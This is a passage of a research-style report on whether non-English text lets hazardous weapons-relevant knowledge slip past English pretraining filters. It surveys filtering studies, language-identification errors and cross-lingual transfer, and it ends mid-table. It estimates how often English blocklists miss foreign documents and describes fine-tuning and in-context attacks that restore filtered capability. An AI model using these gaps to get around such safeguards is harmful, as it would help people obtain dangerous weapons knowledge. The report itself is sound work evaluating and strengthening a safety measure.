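# Whether non-English text materially weakens the filtering of hazardous knowledge from pretraining data

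## What is hazard filtering, and what would count as weakening it?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text called a corpus. A corpus can contain trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages. Developers use programs to remove duplicates, spam and poor writing from it, and some now also use a program to remove text that teaches weapons-relevant or similarly dangerous technical knowledge. This last step is called hazard filtering. The filters described in open research work on English, but the web contains text in many languages, so a model may still learn from a Russian or Portuguese page what the filter removed in English. How much this weakens the protection is an open question.

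The older approach leaves the knowledge in the model and suppresses it afterwards. A developer can train the finished model to refuse certain requests, or apply an "unlearning" method that adjusts the network until it does badly on the subject. Both are fragile once outsiders have the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because they can then fine-tune it, or train it a little further on text they choose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed attempts to make such safeguards tamper-resistant and concluded that several hundred fine-tuning steps (individual adjustments of the weights) or fewer consistently undo them. They quote an explanation from earlier work that training after the fact usually changes the model's behaviour only superficially and leaves the underlying capability in place. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025)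 similarly observe, about unsafe text in general, that patterns a model has learned in pretraining are hard to remove later.

A company that serves a model only through its own website can monitor inputs and outputs. If it releases the weights for anyone to download, it can't monitor how those copies are used or withdraw them. The case for filtering hazardous knowledge out of the pretraining data is therefore strongest for open models, though it holds for closed ones too.

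### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Suppose a corpus of 10,000 documents contains 100 hazardous ones, and a filter removes 240 documents, 90 of them hazardous. Its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and its precision is 90 out of 240, or 37.5%. The filter has also removed 150 harmless documents, and the 10 hazardous documents it missed, called the leakage, remain in the training data. A developer can usually raise recall by removing anything that looks faintly suspicious, but this lowers precision.

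Now suppose that 90 of the 100 hazardous documents are in English and 10 are in other languages, and that the filter caught 88 of the English ones and 2 of the others. Overall recall is still 90%, but recall is about 98% on English (r_E) and 20% on other languages (r_N), and 8 of the 10 leaked documents are not in English. Someone who tested this filter only on English documents would report 98% recall and would not know that most of the residue, the hazardous text left in the corpus, is in other languages. The figures in this example are invented, but every recall figure that follows comes from a test set that is in English or whose language is unstated.

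### The main experiment

*Deep Ignorance*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the most detailed public study of hazard filtering. The team worked on biology and measured success with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of 1,273 questions. Experts wrote the questions to cover proxy knowledge, meaning harmless facts and techniques close to what someone would need to make biological weapons. The test's makers also supply a "forget set" of 24,453 scientific papers full of proxy knowledge and a "retain set" of 66,360 papers on general biology, which a model should still know.

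The filter has two stages, the first of which is a keyword blocklist. To build it, the team used Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, to extract technical terms from 15,231 of the forget-set papers. They then asked the same model whether each term on its own was relevant to biological risk, and dropped terms that appeared too often in general biology, leaving 6,178. A simple text search checks every document in the corpus for these terms, and documents with fewer than two stay in without further checks. In pretraining, 91.58% of documents passed this way.

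Documents with two or more terms go to the second stage, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text contains proxy knowledge. The team built it by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the team had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles, and added web pages that Llama had labelled. They set the threshold at 0.0105, so an estimated probability of about 1% was enough to remove a document.

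Only documents that the blocklist flags reach the classifier, so the pipeline's recall in any language cannot exceed that of a list of terms.

To measure the effects of filtering, the team trained several models from scratch that differed only in their data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and was trained on 550 billion tokens, made up of 500 billion of web text followed by 50 billion of higher-quality, more scientific text in a final phase called annealing. In both main variants, the blocklist alone filtered the web text, removing the 8.42% of documents that contained at least two listed terms. The "strong" filter applied the same rule to the annealing documents and removed 9.36% of them. The "weak" filter sent the flagged annealing documents to the classifier for review and removed 4.96%. Using both the blocklist and the classifier throughout added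 0.83% to the computation of a training run, while the weak filter added 0.61%.

On held-out labelled documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98%. Its precision was 58%, or 44% when the test included web pages. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure either figure on the corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They expect that the filters discard a lot of harmless text. Their samples of removed documents include a report on oil prices and an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament, both apparently removed because they mention the pandemic.

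The scores below come from the paper and from the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. The "robust" version of WMDP-Bio leaves out 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the "cloze" version, the model is never shown the options together, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Guessing gives 25% on either version. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

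| Filter | Web documents removed | WMDP-Bio, robust | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Strong: blocklist alone throughout | 8.42% | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Weak: classifier added in annealing | 8.42% | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Extra weak: both stages throughout, lenient threshold | 0.94% | 38.02% | 29.37% | 44.13% |

The two main filters brought the models down to about the level of guessing on the cloze version and removed between two fifths and a half of the score above chance on the robust version. Some of the remaining score on the robust version may not reflect knowledge, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio set. General knowledge hardly suffered, which surprised the team because they had removed about a twelfth of the web documents.

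The last row is the closest the study comes to measuring leakage. Raising the threshold to 0.5 let most of the flagged documents back in, and the average drop on the two versions of the test shrank to about three fifths of the drop under the strong filter. So a looser filter restores a noticeable part of the capability. Nobody knows how much proxy text came back, so the row can't be used to calculate a rate per token.

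The result that drew the most attention was the filtered models' resistance to tampering. The team fine-tuned them on the forget set itself for two passes, or 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Scores rose but stayed noticeably below those of the unfiltered model. By comparison, circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the network's internal activity on hazardous text, did as well as filtering before any tampering but failed after a small amount of fine-tuning, even on ordinary encyclopedia articles. In the blog post accompanying the paper, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the team claims resistance and not robustness, because they do not expect filtering to hold no matter how much good data an attacker has. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing power is no obstacle, but data may be. The WMDP project's papers and questions cost over $200,000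 to put together, and truly hazardous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

Filtering fails when the prompt supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions from abstracts in the forget set and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it. A model with a search tool is in much the same position as one given the abstract. Circuit breaking worked in this test, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text defeated all the defences, whether they were used alone or together.

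Filtering out toxic text does not seem to work nearly as well as filtering out hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues attacked a model from Maini and colleagues whose training data had been filtered for toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than the unfiltered version, and easier to push into it with examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a manner of responding can emerge from almost any text, while precise technical knowledge comes from a small subset of documents. If they are right, this explains why filtering works for biology and why a few missed documents might matter, in whatever language.

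The study did not test filtering in other languages. The appendices describe DCLM, the source of the web text, as an English-language corpus and state that the classifier was trained only on English text. They do not state the blocklist's language, but its hundred printed sample terms are English technical vocabulary, along with Latin names and abbreviations that English papers use. The EleutherAI model card says the models work only in English. Other languages appear once in the results, in a case where the filter apparently removed harmless text rather than missing hazardous text. The weak filter removed a set of English-to-French translation exercises from the annealing documents, including one about drought monitoring, and the team suspects that text of this kind confused the English-trained classifier. The results therefore show only that an English filter can protect an English model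 trained on an English corpus.

### Anthropic's experiment, and what developers disclose

In the same month, August 2025, Anthropic published a smaller account, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It compared classifiers ranging from simple name matching to a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what to flag. No labelled documents existed, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful and harmless ones. On this synthetic test, the instructed large model had the highest F1 score, 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1), and a much smaller fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so the researchers used the small one to scan it.

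Chen and colleagues then pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, give or take 0.4 points, with no significant drop on general knowledge, code or prose. The "33%" in their summary is this 2.9-point fall divided by the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 46% of the score above chance on the full WMDP-Bio test. The two results are roughly similar in size, but the models and questions differ too much for a closer comparison. Chen and colleagues do not state the languages of their corpus or classifier, and they leave resistance to fine-tuning to future work.

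The same post reports a variant that failed. The instructed large model had ranked first on the synthetic test, but when it was added as a second check on what the small model had flagged, the filter stopped working and the score on weapons questions rose slightly. The post suggests that real web documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones. If moving from machine-written English to web English can make a filter fail, a high score on an English test is weak evidence that the filter will work on Chinese or Arabic.

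Developers of large commercial models disclose much less. Several have said that they filter pretraining data for harmful content, and in 2025 EleutherAI cited the model card of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, as an example. EleutherAI complained that no provider described its method, how much data it removed or the measured effect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which covers a method that drops single tokens rather than whole documents, still describes data filtering as mostly neglected in research beyond the two studies above.

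At least one developer published a detailed disclosure about languages in 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) breaks down the 23.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain Beam, an open-weight model. Multilingual web text makes up 5% of those tokens, compared with about 12% of the distinct text Reflection AI had collected, because the company repeated its English, code and science data but used only part of its multilingual data. The 5% may understate the presence of other languages. Reflection AI separated pages on mathematics, code and science before sorting the rest by language, so a German chemistry page could be in the science portion, which is 24% of the training mixture and has no breakdown by language. Most hazardous text is likely to be on technical pages like these.

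### What would count as material

Any filter will miss some hazardous text, including some in languages other than English. The weakening should count as material only if it changes something of consequence, and such a change could appear in three places.

The most direct measure of weakening is the proxy score. If a model trained with the non-English leakage does better on WMDP-Bio than one trained without it, the first model has learned something from the leakage. But the measure is coarse, because sampling error alone is about 1.7 percentage points on the 868 robust questions, and the whole effect of filtering was 8 or 9 points. A leak that undid less than about a fifth of that effect would be hard to detect by comparing a single pair of models.

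Filtering can also be weakened without changing test scores. A better measure then is how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the capability. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still had not caught up with the unfiltered one after 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. If leakage meant that 30 million tokens were enough, the model would have lost most of its resistance to tampering, but a multiple-choice test given before the fine-tuning might not detect the loss. This is a particular worry with other languages, because knowledge a model learned in Russian might barely affect its English test scores and yet be quickly recovered by fine-tuning in English. That is a conjecture, but it is a reason not to rely on English scores alone.

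The last test is whether the gap would change anyone's decision about releasing the model. Doubt can affect that decision as much as measured harm can. Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make such weapons. A developer who justifies publishing a model's weights by saying it lacks hazardous knowledge has a weaker argument if nobody has checked the other languages, even if the gap turns out to be harmless. In that case the filtering gives less assurance but the same protection, and assurance is easier to restore. A leak can also be measurable and change no decision, for instance when the model has a search tool that would find the same text anyway.

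Whether non-English text passes any of these tests depends on four quantities. The first is the non-English hazard share (s), the fraction of a corpus's hazardous text that is in other languages, which may differ from those languages' share of the whole corpus. The second is the fraction of that text the filters miss. The third is transfer efficiency (t), which is how much a non-English token adds to the model's capability in English compared with an English token on the same subject. This matters because the tests are in English and many users would ask in English. The fourth is the dose-response, which is how capability rises with the amount of text on a subject. A small leak is serious if the model gains most of the capability from the first few documents, but not if it needs a large amount of text. If any one of the four were close to zero, the leak would be harmless whatever the other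 three were.

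## How much hazardous non-English text is in an English-dominated corpus, and how much do filters miss?

There seem to be no published measurements of the non-English hazard share (s), which is a property of the corpus, or of recall on other languages (r_N), which is a property of the filter. Both can be roughly estimated from existing data on the languages of web pages, the foreign text that slips into English corpora, and a sample of terms from the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist.

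### How much of the text is in other languages

Most large pretraining corpora start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies part of the web and lets anyone download the copies. The April 2026 copy has about 2.19 billion pages, according to Hugging Face (2026).

English's share of the web depends on what one counts. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put English at 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026, with Spanish and German at about 6% each. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, which counts pages instead of sites, puts English at about 20% and Chinese at 19%. The gap depends partly on which sites are included, since OBDILCI puts Chinese below 3% on a list of heavily visited sites. Common Crawl acknowledges that its archive over-represents English, and it launched a project in December 2024 to correct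 this. About half English is therefore a reasonable working figure for the raw crawl, though it could be far off.

Common Crawl also publishes language statistics, but they omit much of the text that matters most here. A program called CLD2 assigns each page up to three languages, and the statistics count only the main one. CLD2 has so far processed only HTML pages, but Hugging Face found that the April 2026 crawl also contains tens of millions of PDF files, the usual format for scientific papers and theses.

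Training corpora contain a much larger share of English than Common Crawl does. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated the language mix of the training data for widely used open-weight models without seeing that data. The researchers had each model write 1,000-token passages from an empty prompt, identified the language of each passage, and used the resulting mix as their estimate. English's estimated share was far above its share of Common Crawl. The method assumes that the text a model writes without a prompt resembles its pretraining data, and later training could weaken that resemblance. The researchers could check the method against Llama 2, released in 2023, because its developer, Meta, is one of the few to have published a breakdown of training data by language.

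Outsiders have to estimate a corpus's language mix because developers disclose so little. *What Carries Forward* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, lists the language composition of all text data as a separate item that developers should report. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) criticizes many developers for publishing only a total token count.

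Developers who publish a language breakdown often have a particular interest in other languages. English makes up about 67% of the 6.1 trillion tokens used to train *MrBERT* (2026), a multilingual text encoder, and 68.6% of the 70 billion used to train *Mimir* (2026), a small English and Danish model. Both corpora contain far more non-English text than an English-dominated corpus would. Reflection AI's Beam, whose training mixture is 5% multilingual web text, is a better guide to English-dominated corpora.

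Even a small percentage of a corpus this large is a lot of text. One percent of 15 trillion tokens is 150 billion, more than twice the size of the Mimir corpus. Beam's 5% is about 1.2 trillion tokens.

"English-dominated" therefore covers two kinds of corpus. Some developers try to keep only English, and any non-English text that remains is accidental. Others, like Reflection AI, deliberately add a modest amount of multilingual text. The amount of non-English text in the two kinds of corpus differs by a factor of ten or more.

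### How language identification lets text in

A developer who wants an English corpus runs a language identifier over the crawl, a small, fast program trained on labelled examples to recognize the letter sequences typical of each language. It gives each text a language label and a confidence score, and the developer keeps texts that score high enough for English. *Data Caricatures* (2025) lists one such program, a fastText classifier that detects English, among the filters behind well-known corpora. When the program scores whole pages, the developer discards pages in German but usually keeps an English page that contains a few paragraphs of German.

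Language labels are very accurate for large languages. Annotators who checked samples by hand for *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) found that 99% or 100% of the labels were correct in Arabic, Bengali, Catalan, Chinese, Czech and English, but 69% were correct in Asturian, a small language of northern Spain.

Web text is harder for language identifiers than the text most people test them on. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had speakers of many languages label 373,230 lines from web pages in 109 language varieties, and tested eight identifiers. On the languages it covers, the fastText model they used averaged an F1 score of 92.2 on FLORES, a set of clean professional translations, but only 72.6 on the web lines. CLD2 did best on the web lines, with 79.3.

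Ortiz Suarez and colleagues blame the training data. Language identifiers are trained on encyclopedias, government documents and, for hundreds of smaller languages, little besides religious texts. Web pages also mix languages, with English phrases like "Post a Comment" appearing on pages in Indonesian, Vietnamese and Swahili. But these scores probably overstate the problem for languages with a large technical literature, because the project set out to help languages that existing tools serve badly. Polish, for example, contributed a single line.

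English text is also mislabelled as other languages. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web corpus, reports 2 terabytes of text labelled as Dagbani, a language with about a million speakers and very little presence online. Most of it was English and German. The web has so much English that even a tiny error rate can put more English text under a small language's label than there is text in that language.

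Language-labelling errors can let hazardous English text bypass the filter. If a developer runs the hazard filter only on text labelled English, an English technical page mislabelled as Dagbani never goes through it. The developer can easily close this gap by running the English filter on the whole corpus.

### The foreign text in "English" corpora

*Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) is the classic count of accidental non-English text in English training data. Researchers had been surprised that English models could cope with other languages, and Blevins and Zettlemoyer suspected that the models had seen those languages in training. They examined six corpora used to train BERT, RoBERTa and T5, widely used models from 2018 and 2019 that people generally described as English-only.

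They ran fastText on every line and counted a line as foreign if fastText gave another language a confidence above 0.6. For C4, the largest corpus, they ran it on only the first 50 million documents, about 14% of the total, and scaled up the counts. They then drew 200 flagged lines from each corpus and sorted them by hand into six categories: wholly foreign, mixed, translations, English with foreign names, plain English, and no language at all. The last two categories are fastText errors. The percentages in the third column are calculated from the paper's token counts.

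| Corpus | Tokens flagged as non-English | Share of corpus | Errors among 200 flagged lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 322,000 | 0.04% | 28 |
| Stories | 682,000 | 0.01% | 77 |
| English Wikipedia | 983,000 | 0.05% | 25 |
| OpenWebText | 18.6 million | 0.3% | 18 |
| CC-News | 201 million | 1.5% | 6 |
| C4 | 406 million | 0.2–0.3% | 4 |

Non-English text made up 0.78% of RoBERTa's training data. The paper reports 0.22% for C4, which was used to train T5, but its token counts imply a figure closer to 0.3%. The web corpora had the most non-English text and the most reliable counts. In the Stories corpus, over a third of the lines flagged as non-English were errors, many of them snippets of English dialogue. The hand check could not detect non-English lines that the program had missed, so it does not rule out an undercount.

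The mix of languages in accidental foreign text depends on how the corpus was collected and does not follow the distribution of the world's scientific writing. RoBERTa's data contained 42.5 million tokens of Albanian, nearly all from CC-News, and slightly fewer of Spanish. It contained about 1 million tokens of Russian and only 45,000 of Chinese. The sampled part of C4 had 9 million tokens of German, 2.3 million of Russian and 410,000 of Chinese.

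Even these traces seem to have taught the models something about other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested how well each model predicted text in 41 languages, measured in bits per character (lower is better). On average, BERT, which had seen very little non-English text, did worse than the multilingual models by 2.51 bits, while RoBERTa did worse by 0.87. They also tested part-of-speech tagging (marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on). RoBERTa was 12.5 points behind the best comparable multilingual model before fine-tuning, when they read the tags off its internal state, and 2.65 points behind afterward. T5 beat a multilingual version of BERT at tagging German and Portuguese.

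RoBERTa did better in languages it had seen more of, with a rank correlation between amount of text and performance of 0.5 to 0.7 in strength, depending on the task and model size. The correlation was weaker for BERT and close to zero for T5. Blevins and Zettlemoyer attribute these differences largely to tokenization, the step that splits text into tokens. T5's tokenizer replaced about 40% of tokens in Arabic, Greek and Hebrew with an "unknown" placeholder, so the model could hardly have learned from them. RoBERTa's tokenizer works on bytes and can represent any text.

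These results are correlations, and the study did not train the same models on purely English text for comparison. The tests also did not involve any facts. A model needs some knowledge of Spanish to predict the next letters of a Spanish sentence and identify its verbs, but it can do both without having learned any chemistry from Spanish text. The study therefore shows that a model can learn some of a language from traces of it, which is a much weaker claim than that it can learn technical content from those traces.

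*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) audited the corpora used to train Goldfish, a family of small monolingual models, and found similar proportions. English made up roughly 0.1% of the text in the larger corpora. The smaller, noisier corpora contained more foreign text, up to 2.14% of lines in the Swahili corpus.

If a modern corpus of 15 trillion tokens had T5's rate of 0.22%, it would contain 33 billion tokens of accidental foreign text. At RoBERTa's rate, it would contain 117 billion. But if about half of the raw crawl was foreign and 0.3% of C4 is, then language filtering and the rest of the cleaning removed more than 99% of the foreign text. No published hazard filter has a higher reported recall, even in English. The remaining text is also probably less useful to a model than its volume suggests, because a foreign quotation on an English page is more likely to remain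 than a complete foreign paper.

When a developer keeps only English text, the language filter removes most of the hazardous text in other languages as a side effect. A developer who deliberately adds 5% multilingual text relies on the hazard filter alone to screen it.

### From foreign text to hazardous foreign text

If hazardous text were spread evenly across languages, s would equal the non-English share of the corpus. It is probably spread unevenly, and most of the reasons for this make s smaller.

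Scientists publish mostly in English, and the large international indexes of scientific papers consist overwhelmingly of English-language articles. These indexes overrepresent English, however, because their selection of journals is biased toward it. National journals, textbooks, theses and manuals are more often in the local language. No one seems to have counted how much of all technical writing is in each language, let alone how much of the hazardous part.

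Developers then add more English scientific text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues took about 30% of the tokens in the final training phase from academic and reference sources, mainly a large collection of papers. The papers that define their proxy knowledge come from PubMed, an index of biomedical research that is mostly in English. Such additions increase the amount of technical text in English but not in other languages.

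Quality filters could raise or lower the share of hazardous non-English text in a corpus. *What Are They Filtering Out* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English models, then ran seven common filters on samples of English web pages and measured how many mentions of named people each removed. Quality filters removed far more than toxicity filters did. Filters that keep only text resembling Wikipedia removed 11% to 17% of the mentions, depending on the group of people, and filters modelled on pages recommended by Reddit users removed 33% to 45%. Word lists for toxic language removed at most about 4%, and toxicity classifiers less than 1%.

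Stranisci and Hardmeier tested only English text, so the rest of this paragraph is conjecture about other languages. A quality filter that prefers encyclopedic prose should favour technical writing over chat and shopping pages. If a developer builds such a filter for each language, the non-English part of the corpus could contain a higher share of technical text than the non-English web does. A single filter trained on English and applied to every language might discard good non-English writing along with the bad.

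The concentration of science in English can make s much smaller than the foreign share of the corpus. Suppose English makes up half of the web and 90% of the relevant technical text. A foreign page is then one ninth (10/90) as likely to be technical as an English one. In a corpus that is 5% foreign, the foreign part contributes 5 × 1/9, or about 0.56, for every 95 that the English part contributes, so s is about 0.6%.

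In general, if g is the foreign share of the corpus and k is how likely a foreign page is to be hazardous relative to an English page, then

s = gk / (gk + 1 − g).

If English makes up half of the web and a fraction p of the relevant technical text, k is (1 − p)/p. The table gives s for several values of g and p. The last column assumes that hazardous text is spread across languages in the same proportions as other text, so s equals the non-English share of the corpus.

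| Foreign share of corpus (g) | p = 95% | p = 90% | p = 80% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (accidental) | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.13% | 0.5% |
| 5% (as in Beam's web text) | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 10% |

For a corpus with a deliberate multilingual portion of about 5%, a fair central estimate of s is 1%, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 5%. For a corpus meant to be purely English, a fair estimate is 0.1%, with a range of 0.03% to 0.5%. Most of the uncertainty comes from p, which is an assumed value. If OBDILCI is right that only a fifth of web pages are in English, non-English pages are even less likely to be technical compared with English ones, and every figure in the table falls to about a quarter of its current value.

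The main risk of underestimating s comes from science collections whose languages nobody has reported. Beam's science portion, which would contain any non-English science pages, is almost five times as large as the multilingual web text. If one in ten pages in the science portion were non-English, s could be near 10%, because the technical text is in that portion.

Converting s into a number of tokens requires an estimate of how much of the corpus is on the subject. The lenient filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 1% of web documents. If 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus were proxy text, that would be 150 billion tokens, and an s of 1% would mean 1.5 billion of them were in other languages. That is five times as much text as the paper used in its fine-tuning attack, though only a small fraction of it would be hazardous rather than merely close to the subject.

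### What an English blocklist catches

The *Deep Ignorance* filter removes a document only if it contains at least two listed terms, so its recall on non-English papers depends on how many of those terms are spelled the same in other languages.

By a rough count, about a quarter of the 100 sample terms that O'Brien and colleagues printed would probably appear unchanged in a German or Portuguese paper. These include the Latin names of a tick and a mosquito, names of virus groups, abbreviations for genes and proteins, a drug name, and the brand names of laboratory kits. Such names often stay in Latin letters in Russian or Chinese papers too. Another tenth or so are borderline because their spelling changes slightly between languages. The rest are English phrases such as "immunosuppressive therapies", "firefly luciferase" and "clinical and serological follow-up", which a translator would replace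 entirely.

Filtering test questions out of training data shows the same pattern. *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, did this by searching for runs of eight matching tokens. In a test, the search matched an English maths problem to its Urdu version, with an overlap of 0.62, because only the instructions differed and the mathematics was the same. A search of this type would have found little or nothing if the problem had been in ordinary prose.

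One can turn the count of terms into an estimate of recall, with a simplifying assumption. Suppose that listed terms are scattered at random over hazardous documents, with an average of λ per document. The number of terms in a document then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding at least two is

1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ).

On the team's English test set, the blocklist caught 98% of proxy documents, which corresponds to an average of about 5.8 blocklist terms per document (λ). If a quarter of the terms survive translation, λ falls to about 1.5 and recall to 43%. Recall is 58% if a third survive and 12% if only a tenth do. The loss is steeper because the filter requires two terms rather than one.

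The true figure could be lower or higher than 43%. Many of the surviving terms are very specific, such as the catalogue number of a single gene sequence, and appear in fewer documents than common English phrases do. This would bring recall closer to 12%. But documents vary in how many listed terms they contain. A long paper may contain dozens and would be caught even after losing three quarters of them, while a short web page might have contained only two to begin with. Many foreign-language journals also print an English abstract and list English titles in their references, and two listed terms anywhere in the file are enough for the filter to catch it. Among foreign documents, an English blocklist is therefore most likely to catch full scientific papers and more likely to miss lecture notes, manuals and forum posts, which have no English abstract.

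For the blocklist alone, 40% is a reasonable guess at r_N, and the plausible range runs from about 10% to 80%.

### What an English classifier adds

In the two-stage version of the filter, the classifier runs only on text the blocklist has flagged, so it can lower r_N but not raise it.

How an encoder trained on English will score a Russian or Turkish page is hard to predict. The score may be low because the encoder detects nothing related to the hazardous subject. But unfamiliar text can also produce erratic scores, which could easily exceed the low threshold of about 1% used in *Deep Ignorance*. This is probably why the filter removed French translation exercises from the training data. Their removal suggests that the filter would also remove some hazardous foreign documents because of their unfamiliar language rather than their content.

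O'Brien and colleagues split long documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. This also helps, because a foreign paper could be removed for its English abstract alone. In a foreign document with no English, the classifier can use only scattered names and symbols.

Nobody has published the classifier's recall on foreign text. If it removes somewhat more than half of the hazardous foreign documents that the blocklist flags, r_N for the two stages together is about 25%, but it could be as low as 5% or nearly as high as for the blocklist alone. A classifier that reads every document would not be limited by the blocklist's recall, but it would depend entirely on how well its encoder works in each language.

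The nearest research is on chatbot safety classifiers and toxicity detectors, which developers do test in several languages, but these tests are a poor guide to how well hazard filters work across languages. They use chatbot requests or abusive comments, which are mostly short and in everyday words, and the classifier has to recognise an intention or a tone. A hazard filter has to recognise a technical subject in a long document, where the names, abbreviations and formulas are often the same in every language. A toxicity detector's failure on Turkish insults therefore doesn't show whether a hazard filter would do better or worse on Turkish virology.

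All these estimates also assume that the developer runs the hazard filter on the non-English text. If that text comes from a separate pipeline with only a quality filter and a toxicity filter, r_N is zero. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the hazard filter was applied, because few recent reports describe the filters used in detail, as Stranisci and Hardmeier found.

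## How much of what a model learns in one language can it use in another?

A Russian page that the filter misses raises a model's score on an English test such as WMDP-Bio only if the model can use in English what it learned from Russian. If transfer efficiency (t) is 1, a token of Russian virology text adds as much to that score as a token of English virology text, and if t is 0, it adds nothing.

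Researchers use "cross-lingual transfer" to mean three different things: learning a language from very little text, applying in one language a skill acquired in another, and recalling in one language a fact read only in another. Only the last two matter for hazardous knowledge, and models transfer skills between languages far better than they transfer facts.

### Languages, skills and facts

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is an early example of a model learning some of a language from very little text. OpenAI had removed non-English pages from the training data, but by its count about 10 megabytes of French remained in the 40-gigabyte corpus. Some of this was in English documents that quote a French phrase and then translate it. GPT-2 learned enough from this text to score 11.5 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations, with a maximum of 100) when translating French into English,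 and 5 in the other direction. These were poor scores, since the best systems that learned to translate without paired texts scored 33.5 from French into English at the time.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer's results and GPT-2's ability in French both show that a model can learn some of a language from very small amounts of text, but neither shows that the model learned the facts in that text.

Skills transfer well between languages. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) separated reasoning tasks into knowledge retrieval and reasoning that needs no outside knowledge. Models transferred the pure reasoning almost perfectly from one language to another, but did much worse when they also had to retrieve knowledge. Pure reasoning also activated more of the same neurons across languages than knowledge retrieval did. The researchers hypothesize that a model reasons with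 shared neurons but stores knowledge separately for each language.

High transfer of skills between languages adds little to the danger from leakage, because the filter never removed those skills. A model trained on trillions of English tokens has already learned from harmless text how to follow a protocol, convert units or work out why an experiment failed. A leaked foreign page can mostly add specific technical content, so the transfer of facts is the better guide to t. Practical know-how probably falls somewhere between facts and skills, and nobody seems to have directly measured how it transfers.

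*Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term "crosslingual knowledge barrier" for models' failure to use knowledge learned in one language when tested in another. The failure occurred even in models that were competitive at translation, and it affected both general and specialist knowledge across a range of models and languages.

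*ECLeKTic* (2025) tests the same thing with facts that have a Wikipedia article in only one language. It tests models on each fact in that language and in others, and measures how often a model that answers correctly in the source language also does so in another. Even the best models of the time did poorly, and larger models recalled more facts overall but weren't much better at transferring them between languages. However, the facts are mostly obscure or local, because famous subjects have articles in many languages. A fact may also appear in other languages elsewhere in the training data, even if Wikipedia has no article on it in those languages.

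*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tracked fact recall across saved versions of a model during training. Recall depended most on how often a fact appeared in the language of the question. Transfer from other languages had a secondary effect, which varied with script. This study was also observational, and frequency, script and subject varied together. Estimating t requires controlling which facts a model sees in which language, as two studies from September 2026 did.

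### Two controlled experiments

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring t directly in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They invented 2,048 facts about things that don't exist, such as a spice called Arqous that comes from celery stalks. For each fact, they had a language model write hundreds of short texts in English, Arabic and Russian, in the style of blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. They then trained bilingual models from scratch on data that included these texts. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of a model's two languages, and the facts covered every combination of these counts. After training, each model answered multiple-choice questions about each fact in both languages.

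The researchers fitted a straight line to the results. If N_A and N_B are the numbers of times a fact appeared in languages A and B, accuracy on questions in A is roughly

accuracy = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B.

Here β_A is the gain from one more appearance of a fact in the language of the question, and β_B is the gain from one more appearance in the other language. The ratio β_B/β_A is t for facts, measured per appearance instead of per token. The figures below average the two directions.

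| Languages | Model size (parameters) | t |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% |

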